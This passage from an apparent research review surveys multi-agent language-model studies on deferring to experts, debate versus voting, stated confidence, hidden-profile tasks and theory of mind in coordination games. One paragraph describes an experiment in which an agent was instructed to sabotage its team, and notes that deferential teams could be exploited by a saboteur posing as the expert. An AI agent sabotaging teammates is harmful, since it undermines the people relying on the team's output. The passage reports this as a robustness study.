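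Updating the track records requires knowing the correct answers or, for open-ended tasks, using GPT-4 as a judge. A company using the system would often have neither the correct answers nor a reliable judge. The version with fixed track records avoids this problem, but it beat majority voting by only about 15 tasks out of 700.

Some of the figures also conflict. Wang and Shu report that MetaCogAgent beat AutoGen by 13 points on the 100 tasks that combine several skills, and treat this as evidence that metacognition helps most there. But MetaCogAgent's overall accuracy of 82.4% means it got about 577 of the 700 tasks right, and the results by difficulty show that 503 of those were among the other 600 tasks. That leaves 74 correct out of 100. The same calculation gives 71 for AutoGen and 75 for majority voting, so the advantage over AutoGen is about 3 points, and voting did slightly better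 than MetaCogAgent.

Without delegation, each agent does the tasks it receives in rotation. This appears to be the same procedure as in the first row of the table, yet its accuracy is 77.3% rather than 61.8%. That difference is larger than the effect of removing any part of the system. The number of calls is also puzzling, since one self-assessment and one solution per task would already make 1,400 calls. The design is a reasonable way to use self-knowledge, but these results can't show how much it helps.

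### When the team has to decide for itself

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of AI agents can match its best member when no program assigns the work. Four agents with equal status answer a problem separately and share their answers. They then discuss it for four rounds, speaking in random order, and each gives a final answer. The majority answer becomes the team's answer.

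The researchers first used three exercises from research on human teams. In two of them, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. They made one agent the expert by giving it the relevant information. Each of these teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, GPT-4o-mini agents or a mixture of the two.

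Some teams knew which agent was the expert and others did not. The gap between their results measures how much a team loses by not knowing who its expert is. Informed teams are also compared with the expert working alone, to measure how much a team loses by failing to use an expert it knows about. The table gives the average error, where error is the total number of places by which items are out of position. The expert's error varied slightly between conditions.

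| Exercise | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference in the survival exercises, even though the instructions told the agents to start from the expert's complete ranking and not to compromise. Four agents who all had the expert information did about as well as one, so discussion alone did not cause the errors.

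The researchers then used 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks, with more varied and mostly stronger models. The teams included GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, although the mathematics team had only older, weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers now chose the expert separately for each question, as a member that had answered correctly on its own or, if none had, the model with the highest accuracy on the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

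| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
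| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% against the best member. These figures compare the scores of teams that did not know which member was the expert with the scores in the last column, which a team would get if it chose a correct member whenever it had one. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the loss is (47.5 − 28)/47.5, or 41.1%. No single model reaches the scores in the last column. Compared with the best single model, these teams were at most 2 points worse on four benchmarks and 10.5 points worse on MATH-500.

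According to the paper's abstract, losses reach 41.1% even when teams know who the expert is, but its results show losses of about 4% to 24% for those teams. These teams also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. On three benchmarks, naming the expert recovered more than half of the loss. The conclusion that teams have more trouble using their experts than identifying them therefore fits the human exercises better than the benchmarks.

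Informed teams had an advantage that they would not have in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the expert. A team that copied the named expert every time would have reached the figures in the last column. Without the correct answers, a team would have to identify its expert from the agents' own confidence, which would be much less reliable.

### Compromise dilutes good and bad advice

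To find out why the informed teams fell short, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify what the agents said in the human exercises. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of its classifications. In one conversation about the Moon, an agent wanted to move a heating unit up to seventh place. The expert refused, explaining that the spacesuits would control the temperature and that the crew would be on the sunlit side. A third agent accepted these points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

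Teams that compromised more often fell further short of their expert, with correlations of 0.55 in the Moon exercise and 0.69 in the election. Teams whose members deferred more often had a smaller shortfall (−0.44 and −0.68). Teams also tended to do worse when their expert gave way. The trends in the yacht exercise were similar but not significant. Compromise may not have caused the worse results, since a confusing discussion could lead to both compromise and errors.

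Compromise would also explain why, in all three exercises, the gap between team and expert grew as team size rose from two to four to eight. If the expert puts an item in the right place and everyone else puts it six places too low, the team's average is wrong by 3 places with two members, 4.5 with four and 5.25 with eight.

Stronger instructions helped in the Moon exercise. An automated search for better wording produced instructions saying that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. These reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert alone still had a lower error of 13.6. A team that follows this advice also has little reason to hold a discussion.

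Averaging limits the influence of a bad member in the same way. In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the results got only slightly worse. They suggest that the tendency to compromise protects teams from sabotage, but they ran each condition only three times, and none of the other agents had expert information. They also never presented the saboteur as the expert, and a team that defers to experts would be vulnerable if it mistook a saboteur for one.

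Human teams seem to make better use of a known expert than AI teams do. Pappu and colleagues tested no people, but they cite earlier experiments in which human teams performed as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was. This seems to contradict the equality bias that Mahmoodi and colleagues found in human pairs. One possible reason for the difference is that an expert can explain why a heating unit is useless, whereas someone who saw a faint difference in contrast has little to explain. Pappu and colleagues suspect that AI agents compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but they didn't test this, for example by comparing models before and after that training.

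### Does discussion beat a plain vote?

In the benchmark results above, where teams combined different models, discussion always beat a vote without discussion, even when nobody named the expert. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, mostly studied copies of the same model and found the opposite. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77% across seven benchmarks when they voted on their first answers. When each copy saw all the others' answers and revised its own before the vote, they averaged 74% after two rounds and 71% after five. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were 72%, 69% and 68%.

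Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. After every round, it adds one count for each answer it has seen, including its own.

Suppose five agents each have six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five will give the right answer. After adding these answers, an agent's expected belief is

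$$\frac{6 + 3}{10 + 5} = 0.6.$$

The belief is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round of debate equals its current value. In this example, a majority vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, because independent errors often cancel out. Voting after one round of debate lowers this slightly to 67.5%, because the agents have all learned from the same five answers and are more likely to make the same mistake.

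The model leaves out the agents' arguments, which a member who knows better might use to persuade the others. Agents that could recognise a good argument would give it more weight than a single vote. However, *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes the gains from debate as unstable and often due more to combining answers than to exchanging information.

### Stating confidence in a debate

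Confidence could help in place of a good argument. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the counting model by weighting each answer by the speaker's confidence. In the example above, suppose a right answer adds 1.5 counts and a wrong one adds 0.5. After a typical round with three right answers and two wrong ones, the belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 10.5/15.5, or about 0.68. If the weights are swapped, so that wrong answers carry the higher confidence, the belief falls to about 0.52. Zhu and colleagues proved that the expected belief in the right answer rises when agents tend to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, which is a condition on discrimination.

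They then trained two small models to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. These models mostly beat a majority vote of the untrained models by less than 2 points, although Llama 3.1 8B gained 6 points on hard science questions. Training itself could explain some of this, so a fairer comparison is with models trained only to choose the best answer. Agents with trained confidence did better than those models in 15 of 16 cases, often by a small margin.

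Most agents have no such training. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini debate either Phi-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. In ordinary debates with Phi-4, when only one model started with the right answer, the two agreed on it less than half the time.

Lin and Hooi then gave the models confidence scores. One type came from the probabilities that a model assigned to the words of its answer. On general knowledge questions, debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 were 80.5% accurate without the scores and 80.1% accurate with these raw scores. Accuracy rose to 83.5% when the researchers corrected each model's scores using its past results.

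This correction made the two models' scores easier to compare. When the models disagreed at the start and had different scores, the correct model was the more confident one in 61% of cases with raw scores and 67% with corrected ones. After one round of debate, this fell to 27% with raw scores and 57% with corrected ones, so following the more confident model would usually have been a mistake with raw scores. Fewer disagreements remained by then, though, and they may have been the harder ones.

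Confidence scores that the models stated in words worked almost as well without correction, with an accuracy of 82.9%. Part of the benefit came from settling the remaining disagreements by choosing the more confident model's answer instead of choosing at random. But each model's own final answers also improved, so the scores must have affected the discussion too.

Confidence can become less useful as a debate continues. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. Their average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speech to 83% at the end. In 62% of debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%, though only one side could win.

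Telling the models about each other's estimates did not help. When a model debated a copy of itself, the average estimate rose from 64% to 75% if estimates were private and from 64% to 74% if they were public. These models had assigned sides and were trying to win, so the effect may be weaker among agents looking for the right answer together. Still, a team may learn more from the confidence agents state before a discussion than from what they state afterwards.

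An agent can also use its initial confidence to decide whether to consult others. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a leader answers alone and a program checks how certain it was of each word in the final answer. If the leader was sure throughout, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, one agent challenges it, and another offers support if the leader is still unsure after revising it. The leader always gives the final answer, so it can accept a correction without having to compromise with the whole team.

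With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, the leader's accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 80.0% for one agent, 86.4% for a vote of seven and 74.8% for full debate. The leader solved only four more problems than the vote, but its method used about a fifth as much text. The gain over a single agent was much smaller with GPT-4.1-mini, where accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.2%.

### When no member has the whole answer

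Sometimes every member of a team starts with the wrong answer because each has only some of the facts. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that one town has hotels, that another has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to a hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and the last knows that a fire is blocking the truck. They must combine these facts to see that both towns are out of reach and that the hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice.

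On 65 such tasks, teams built from 15 different models chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best teams, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. People have this problem too. On three of the tasks, groups of people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

The agents could usually use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 teams were right 3.7% of the time in ordinary discussion and 92.6% of the time when the researchers made every agent reveal all its information at the start. Accuracy also rose to 80% under a milder rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sum up the evidence before voting. Under this rule, the agents weren't told that they had different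 information.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) found a different problem in 1,620 experiments where information was split among the agents. The agents actively shared information but often failed to combine it, and they did worse on complex tasks when one of them spontaneously took the lead. The two results are compatible if some tasks are hard because agents don't know what to share, and others because the combined facts are hard to reason about.

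Accurate confidence can't solve the problem by itself. Chu and Shen (2026) give an example in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent should say there is a 50% chance that the order and delivery match. Both estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the agents work out whether the connectors match. The agents would know if each named the connector it knew about. In a more complex version with 60 orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while sharing the facts gave 60.

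Probabilities are enough in other cases. Chu and Shen also tested three agents that each read a separate sensor on the same machine. The sensors made independent errors, so a program could calculate the exact combined probability from the agents' individual estimates.

### What self-knowledge can do without deference

Suppose a team faces a yes-or-no question. One member is right 90% of the time and the other three are guessing. If all four vote and settle ties at random, the team is right only 65% of the time. Even if the expert knows exactly how reliable it is and tells the others, the team does no better if they still vote for their own guesses.

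If the three guessers recognize that they are guessing and abstain, the expert decides alone and the team is right 90% of the time. Weighting each vote by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the voter's confidence, achieves the same result because a member who is 50% sure then has no influence. But if the guessers also claim to be 90% sure, all the votes count equally and accuracy returns to 65%. The overconfidence of current models is therefore a particular problem when agents will not defer to an expert, because that is when it matters most that the weaker members know their limits.

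Pappu and colleagues tried something similar by letting agents stay silent in any round where they had nothing to add. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks rose from 61% to 63% when no expert was named, but fell from 68% to 66% when one was. This is a limited test of the idea, because the agents could opt out of discussion, whereas the guessers in the example have to withhold their votes.

A program that assigns tasks, such as MetaCogAgent's, also removes the need for agents to defer to each other, because an agent that lacks the skill gets no vote when another agent is confident enough to take over. But the same confidence estimate must still mean the same thing for every agent, just as it must when two people follow whichever of them is more confident.

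With the connectors, each agent needs to recognise which of its facts the other lacks. Abstaining or delegating would not help, because both agents already know exactly how uncertain they are.

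## When does modelling a partner's mind help AI agents coordinate?

Recognising which facts a partner lacks requires theory of mind. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2024) argues that AI systems with this ability would make mixed groups of people and machines more effective, partly because the ability predicts how well human groups perform. The paper illustrates the argument with simple mathematical models and does not test current AI agents. Tests on language models show that theory of mind can also hinder coordination. Agents coordinate badly when they reason about each other at the wrong depth, and an agent that describes its partner's mind correctly may still choose the wrong action.

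### Reasoning at the right depth

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, turn the orders of theory of mind into a rule for choosing actions. An agent of order 0 picks the action that looks best in the current situation $s$. An agent $i$ of any higher order $k$ predicts the action $\hat a_j$ of its partner $j$, which it assumes to have order $k-1$, and chooses the best reply:

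$$\hat a_j = \pi_j^{(k-1)}(s), \qquad \pi_i^{(k)}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q(s, \hat a_j, a)$$

Here $\pi_j^{(k-1)}(s)$ is what a partner of order $k-1$ would do, $Q$ is the value of the two actions to the team, and arg max gives the action $a$ that makes $Q$ largest.

Mu and colleagues tested these definitions in a game of 15 rounds. In each round, two agents choose A or B without communicating. Each earns 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so each can earn at most 75. Each agent sees what its partner chose in the previous round. The researchers start every game as if both agents had just made the same choice, because agents that happen to differ at the start usually keep differing.

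Suppose both have just chosen A:

- An agent of order 0 expects A again and switches to B.
- An agent of order 1 expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- An agent of order 2 expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

Two order-1 agents both stay with A and earn nothing. They reason the same way every round, so each waits forever for the other to switch. Two order-0 agents both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and keep alternating. If an order-0 agent plays an order-1 agent, only the order-0 agent switches. Their choices now differ, and neither has a reason to change again. Order-0 and order-2 agents always make the same choice in this game, so they fail with each other but succeed with order-1 agents.

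The researchers ran each pairing 30 times with agents built on Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested a version of the game in which agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option. They then added three tasks with more possible actions. In two, agents cross a grid towards separate goals and may not enter the same square or swap places. The second grid is so narrow that one agent has to step away from its goal to let the other pass. In the third task, adapted from the video game Overcooked, two cooks make and deliver onion soup in a symmetrical kitchen. The table shows average points in the game and average steps to finish the other tasks. Unfinished attempts count as 30 steps on the grids and 100 in the kitchen.

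| Orders of the two agents | Game, last choice visible | Game, totals visible | First grid | Narrow grid | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 50 |

For pairs of agents with different orders, each figure is the average of two sets of games with the roles reversed. Before averaging, the unsuccessful pairs scored between 0 and 22. They scored their few points when agents could see the totals, because repeated switching made both options equally common, and a small random variation could then break the deadlock.

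Two agents that ignored each other and flipped a coin in every round would average 37.5 points, so reasoning about the partner at the wrong depth was worse than not doing so at all.

### Working out the partner's order

Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order as they play. It keeps three imaginary partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and repeats three steps:

1. Each imaginary partner predicts the real partner's next action.
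2. The agent selects one of these predictions according to how accurate each imaginary partner has been, and chooses the best reply to it.
3. It sees what the real partner does and counts an error for each imaginary partner that was wrong.

The researchers tried two ways of selecting a prediction. "Follow the leader" uses the prediction of the imaginary partner with the fewest errors. "Hedge" picks an imaginary partner at random, giving each a weight of $e^{-n}$, where $n$ is its number of errors.

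Suppose the real partner has order 1 and both agents have just chosen A. The imaginary partner of order 1 predicts A, and the other two predict B. When the real partner chooses A, Hedge's probability for order 1 rises from 33% to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-1}} \approx 58\%.$$

If the agents clash again, it rises to 79%. Once their choices differ, all three imaginary partners predict no further change, so the agent learns nothing more about its partner's order, which it no longer needs to know.

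Follow the leader scored 75 points with partners of order 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of order 1, because it lost one round. Hedge scored between 70 and 73. With partners of fixed order, both versions also did about as well in the kitchen as the successful pairs in the table.

Pairing two copies of the adaptive agent was a harder test. Two copies using follow the leader scored 0 because they saw equivalent histories, reached the same estimate and revised it at the same moment, so their choices always matched. Two copies using Hedge scored 68 when they could see the last choice and 64 when they could see the totals. Their random selections sometimes differed, which broke the deadlock without either agent understanding its partner better.

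A much simpler rule does about as well in this game. An agent that chooses at random until the two choices differ, and then sticks to its choice, loses one round on average. It would score about 70 with a copy of itself or with a partner of order 0, 1 or 2. So the game is good evidence that mismatched orders can do harm, but weak evidence that agents need theory of mind to avoid that harm.

The kitchen is a better test, since random movement would rarely produce soup. In games between different types of agent, the adaptive agent took 48 or 49 steps on average, while fixed-order agents took 56 to 65. An agent trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method took 49, so an agent could do well without explicitly reasoning about its partner's order.

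### When the order matters less

Agents of the same order fail in these tasks because both see the same situation and reason the same way, so they make the same choice. This is harmless if they earn points for choosing alike. If both have just chosen A, they will choose A again whatever their order. But even then, two agents of order 0 that start from different choices would each copy the other's last choice and swap indefinitely. The problem arises when several joint plans are equally good and the agents have no shared way to settle on one.

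Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar contrast in single-round games. They told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model. They scored each pair from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 meaning that the pair did only as well as an equilibrium of independent players. Several small open models did well when both players had to choose the same option. When the players had to choose different options, Gemma 2 9B and two Gemma 3 models scored below −0.5. An agent that knows its partner is identical can predict that its partner will choose the same option, but this doesn't tell either of them how to choose differently.

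Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better at choosing a different option from their own copy. They might have used a convention, such as letting player 1 take the first option, but it is unclear whether they could have. Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies as players 1 and 2 but also say that the copies had no player number to break the tie with.

Designers can make agents differ from one another, for example by assigning them personalities. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If the target is 500 and all ten guess 60, the total is 100 too high. If each then lowers its guess by 20, the total is 100 too low, and the group keeps overshooting.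 Giving the agents different personalities made them behave in consistently different ways. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement one another.

According to Mu and colleagues, the order matters less when agents have a wider choice of acceptable actions and when they reason less consistently. They tested this by adding a third option to the game and raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Pairs one order apart now scored between 47 and 74 points, and the other pairs between 35 and 66. Choosing at random would have scored 50. Because the researchers made both changes together, the experiment does not separate their effects.

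These experiments also assume that an agent has a stable order. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft on the older Qwen 2.5 models, provides some evidence for this. People usually contribute less to a common pot as a public goods game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models cooperated less when the game had a fixed end, but they did not stop cooperating in the last round. Teo concludes that they recall one depth of reasoning for a type of game and do not adjust it as they play. General agreeableness might produce the same pattern, and Teo cites a study in which other models did defect in the last round.

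Deeper reasoning is not clearly more useful in practice either. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models understood what a hint was meant to convey, and how well they predicted another player's interpretation of it. The models' game scores correlated more strongly with the first skill (0.76) than with the second, which takes deeper reasoning (0.58). The models were also better at the first skill. More capable models may just be better at everything, so the correlations do not show that either skill caused the higher scores.

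### Tracking what each partner knows

The right choice in the A-or-B game depends on how the partner thinks, but in other tasks it depends on what the partner knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested the second case with a word-matching game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST). Two copies of a model each receive a profession and see the same four words in random order. They win if they choose the same word without communicating.

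In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon see the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". "Fabric" fits the tailor's profession, "scalpel" fits the surgeon's, "stitches" fits both but less closely, and "bicycle" fits neither. The best word to choose depends on what each of them knows.

| What the players know | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It connects the two professions |
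| The tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's | scalpel | Surgery is the only profession that both know about |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It stands out without any knowledge of either profession |

The instructions also tell each player what the other knows. In the second case, the tailor learns that the surgeon does not know who the tailor is but knows that the tailor has been told about the surgeon. A good tailor would reason roughly that "fabric" is a poor choice because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and that the surgeon can't know that "stitches" connects the two players. Both players know about the surgeon, and "scalpel" is the word most typical of surgeons. The surgeon should reach the same answer through different reasoning, since surgery is all that the surgeon knows the two players have in common.

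Earlier tests often used stories about false beliefs. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally puts an object in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the model has to predict where Sally will look. A model may have seen many such stories in training and be able to answer by repeating the pattern. In EAST, the correct answer for the same four words changes with what the players know, so a model that always looks for the shared word will fail in two of the three conditions.

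Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten scenarios, with three sets of instructions for each condition, which makes 1,260 games. The instructions asked for a word immediately, for step-by-step reasoning, or for reasoning about what each player knows about the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game in the first two conditions. Most of the other models were much less successful:

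- When both players knew both professions, most models failed to agree on the expected word in more than half of their games.
- When only one player knew the other's profession, most models agreed on the expected word about 20% to 30% of the time.
- When neither player knew the other's profession, most models managed 10% to 30% if the instructions told them to consider what each player knew. With the other instructions, almost all of them failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty.

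Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word in one game out of 16, or about 6%. Even the weaker models therefore used some of the information, but far from reliably. Each combination of model, condition and instructions had only ten games, so small differences between models mean little.

The expected answer is also more obvious in some scenarios than in others. "Bicycle" stands out from the tailor's and surgeon's words. When a marine biologist and a mathematics teacher see "coral", "algebra", "school" and "bread", it is harder to say which word everyone would pick. A pair might fail here because no word clearly stands out, even if each player understood perfectly what the other knew.

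Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only leading model in the test, so the results do not show whether other leading models would do as well. It also wrote the scenarios, which may have made the intended associations easier for it to recognise. Finally, it judged the models' written reasoning. The explanations of why pairs failed depend on those judgements, but the success rates do not, because they only require checking whether two words match. Rocca and colleagues inspected the judgements and found them reliable, but did not formally compare them with people's.

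### Treating private knowledge as shared

According to this analysis, many failures came from misjudging what the partner knew. When only one player knew the other's profession, the better-informed player usually caused the mismatch by choosing its own word or the shared one. In one game, the instructions said that the surgeon did not know the other player was a tailor. The tailor wrote that the surgeon did know, and chose "fabric".

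When neither player knew the other's profession, players mostly chose the word associated with their own. One carpenter picked "sawdust", reasoning that the other player might follow the same logic. But a pianist following that logic would pick "crescendo". The carpenter used its own mind as a model of its partner's, and so assumed that its partner shared its private knowledge as well as its way of thinking.

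This error connects theory of mind with self-knowledge. The models rarely misreported their own knowledge when only one player knew the other's profession, but they failed to separate what they alone knew from what both players knew. To avoid the mistake, an agent has to keep track of where each piece of its knowledge came from and who else received it. The teams studied by Li and colleagues had a similar problem when each member held a fact that the others needed, since an agent that assumes everyone knows a fact has no reason to mention it.

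In many failed games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose different words. Sometimes two players understand what the other doesn't know but have no more information to reason from, so each can only pick what seems most likely to stand out to both. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point or Schelling point. For example, people asked to pick the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger often choose 1, 50 or 100.

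*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared the focal points of more than 20 models with those of people in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where many good answers depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. The larger of two open models from OpenAI often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then fell back on a rule such as choosing the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

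Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups because their answers varied less. This matters for EAST, in which each model played only with a copy of itself. Copies can succeed because they share associations, so the same model might do worse with a person or an unrelated model. Aharon and colleagues improved coordination in mixed groups by asking each model to choose the option most culturally relevant to people. This gave the models a common standard without requiring them to reason more deeply about one another.

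### From a correct belief to a useful action

In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict or describe a partner, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that partner. In Hanabi, one could measure the first by how accurately a player infers its hidden cards, and the second by how far the team's score falls short of what it could have been. A player might do well on the first measure but not the second if it infers its cards correctly and then plays the wrong one.

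*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds on the same household tasks. The agents had different private information, could enter different rooms and could send only a few messages. They had to finish a job, such as putting objects in the right places, and then answer questions about what their partners knew. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they had all the information, so that poor navigation alone would not explain a failure.

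In single attempts at the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 3% of the tasks and correctly answered 44% of the questions about its partners' knowledge. Across all seven models, the average score on these questions was 45%, and no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because only the completion figure required three successes. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers produced the hard tasks. A program wrote them after seeing examples, 90% of which were tasks that models had failed to complete. On the standard tasks, where this share was 80%, two Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. So models are not always better at describing a partner's knowledge than at acting on it.

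Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* by changing when an agent acts on its beliefs. In their cooking games, a language model chooses a job that takes several steps, such as chopping or washing up, and a simpler program carries it out. If the partner switches jobs halfway through, the agent may notice but still finish the job it had started.

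The BayesBeliefAgent tracks the probability of each job the partner might be doing. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of the red and blue coins, and predicts how the partner would do each job from how it would do that job itself.

Suppose the agent is chopping and thinks there is a 90% chance that its partner is washing up and a 10% chance that it is about to chop too. The partner steps towards the chopping board. A cook who is washing up would do this 5% of the time, and one who wants to chop would do it 60% of the time. The probability that the partner is about to chop therefore rises to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%.

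The agent also checks how likely the observed action was under its previous estimate. Here the probability is only 5%, so it stops chopping and asks the language model for a new plan. It checks this before updating its beliefs, because the action might no longer look unlikely under the updated estimate. To avoid reacting to every odd movement, it interrupts a job only if its previous estimate was stable and confident and it has not just made a new plan.

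Goel and colleagues compared it with ProAgent, a similar system that does not revise its beliefs about the partner during a job. They counted how often each agent correctly identified the partner's job but chose or continued a job that did not complement it. The table gives the percentages for three kitchens, with ProAgent's first.

| Kitchen | Partner's job identified | Correct belief, unhelpful action | Both doing the same job |
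|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 78 → 79 | 41 → 20 | 30 → 15 |
| Ring | 71 → 71 | 38 → 28 | 30 → 23 |
| Forced Coordination | 60 → 61 | 47 → 42 | 41 → 37 |

The new agent understood its partner no better than ProAgent did, but it performed better because it acted on what it knew in time. In the open kitchen, with partners that preferred plating and washing, it scored 1,533 points and made about two new plans per game in response to surprises. Systems that replanned at regular intervals, after certain events or on the advice of another language model scored about the same but made between 43 and 169 new plans.

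In the same setting, an agent that used its beliefs only to decide when to interrupt a job scored 1,405 points, while one that only passed them to the language model scored 1,190. This difference is uncertain because scores varied by more than 400 points between games. The pattern also did not hold in every setting. Agents trained specifically for such games by reinforcement learning still beat the Bayesian agent in most settings, which Goel and colleagues attribute to weak planning by the language model. The method also needs a list of possible jobs in advance, so it could not recognise a partner doing a job its designers had not listed.

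### Modelling a partner without words

Language models usually reason about a partner in text, which tends to commit them to one guess. An agent might write that its partner is going for a plate, and plan accordingly, when the partner could just as well be going for an onion. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, trained a model to represent its partner with vectors, which are lists of numbers that can reflect several possibilities at once. Training has four steps:

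1. A partner that runs on the same model writes out its reasoning about what to do next.
2. A program records the partner's internal activity at ten points in this text, which gives ten vectors $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$.
3. The agent, which sees only its own situation, predicts ten vectors $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_{10}$.
4. Training adjusts the agent to reduce the difference between the two sets:

$$1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k)$$

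The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so perfect predictions would reduce this quantity to 0. Training never rewards the agent for doing well at the task. After training, the agent produces its ten vectors before it starts to reason and no longer needs access to the partner's thoughts.

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in three Overcooked kitchens. The table gives the average scores.

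| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 94.7 |
| Instructions to think about the partner | 96.4 |
| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Adaptive agent that estimates the partner's order | 98.9 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Access to the partner's actual plans | 117.7 |

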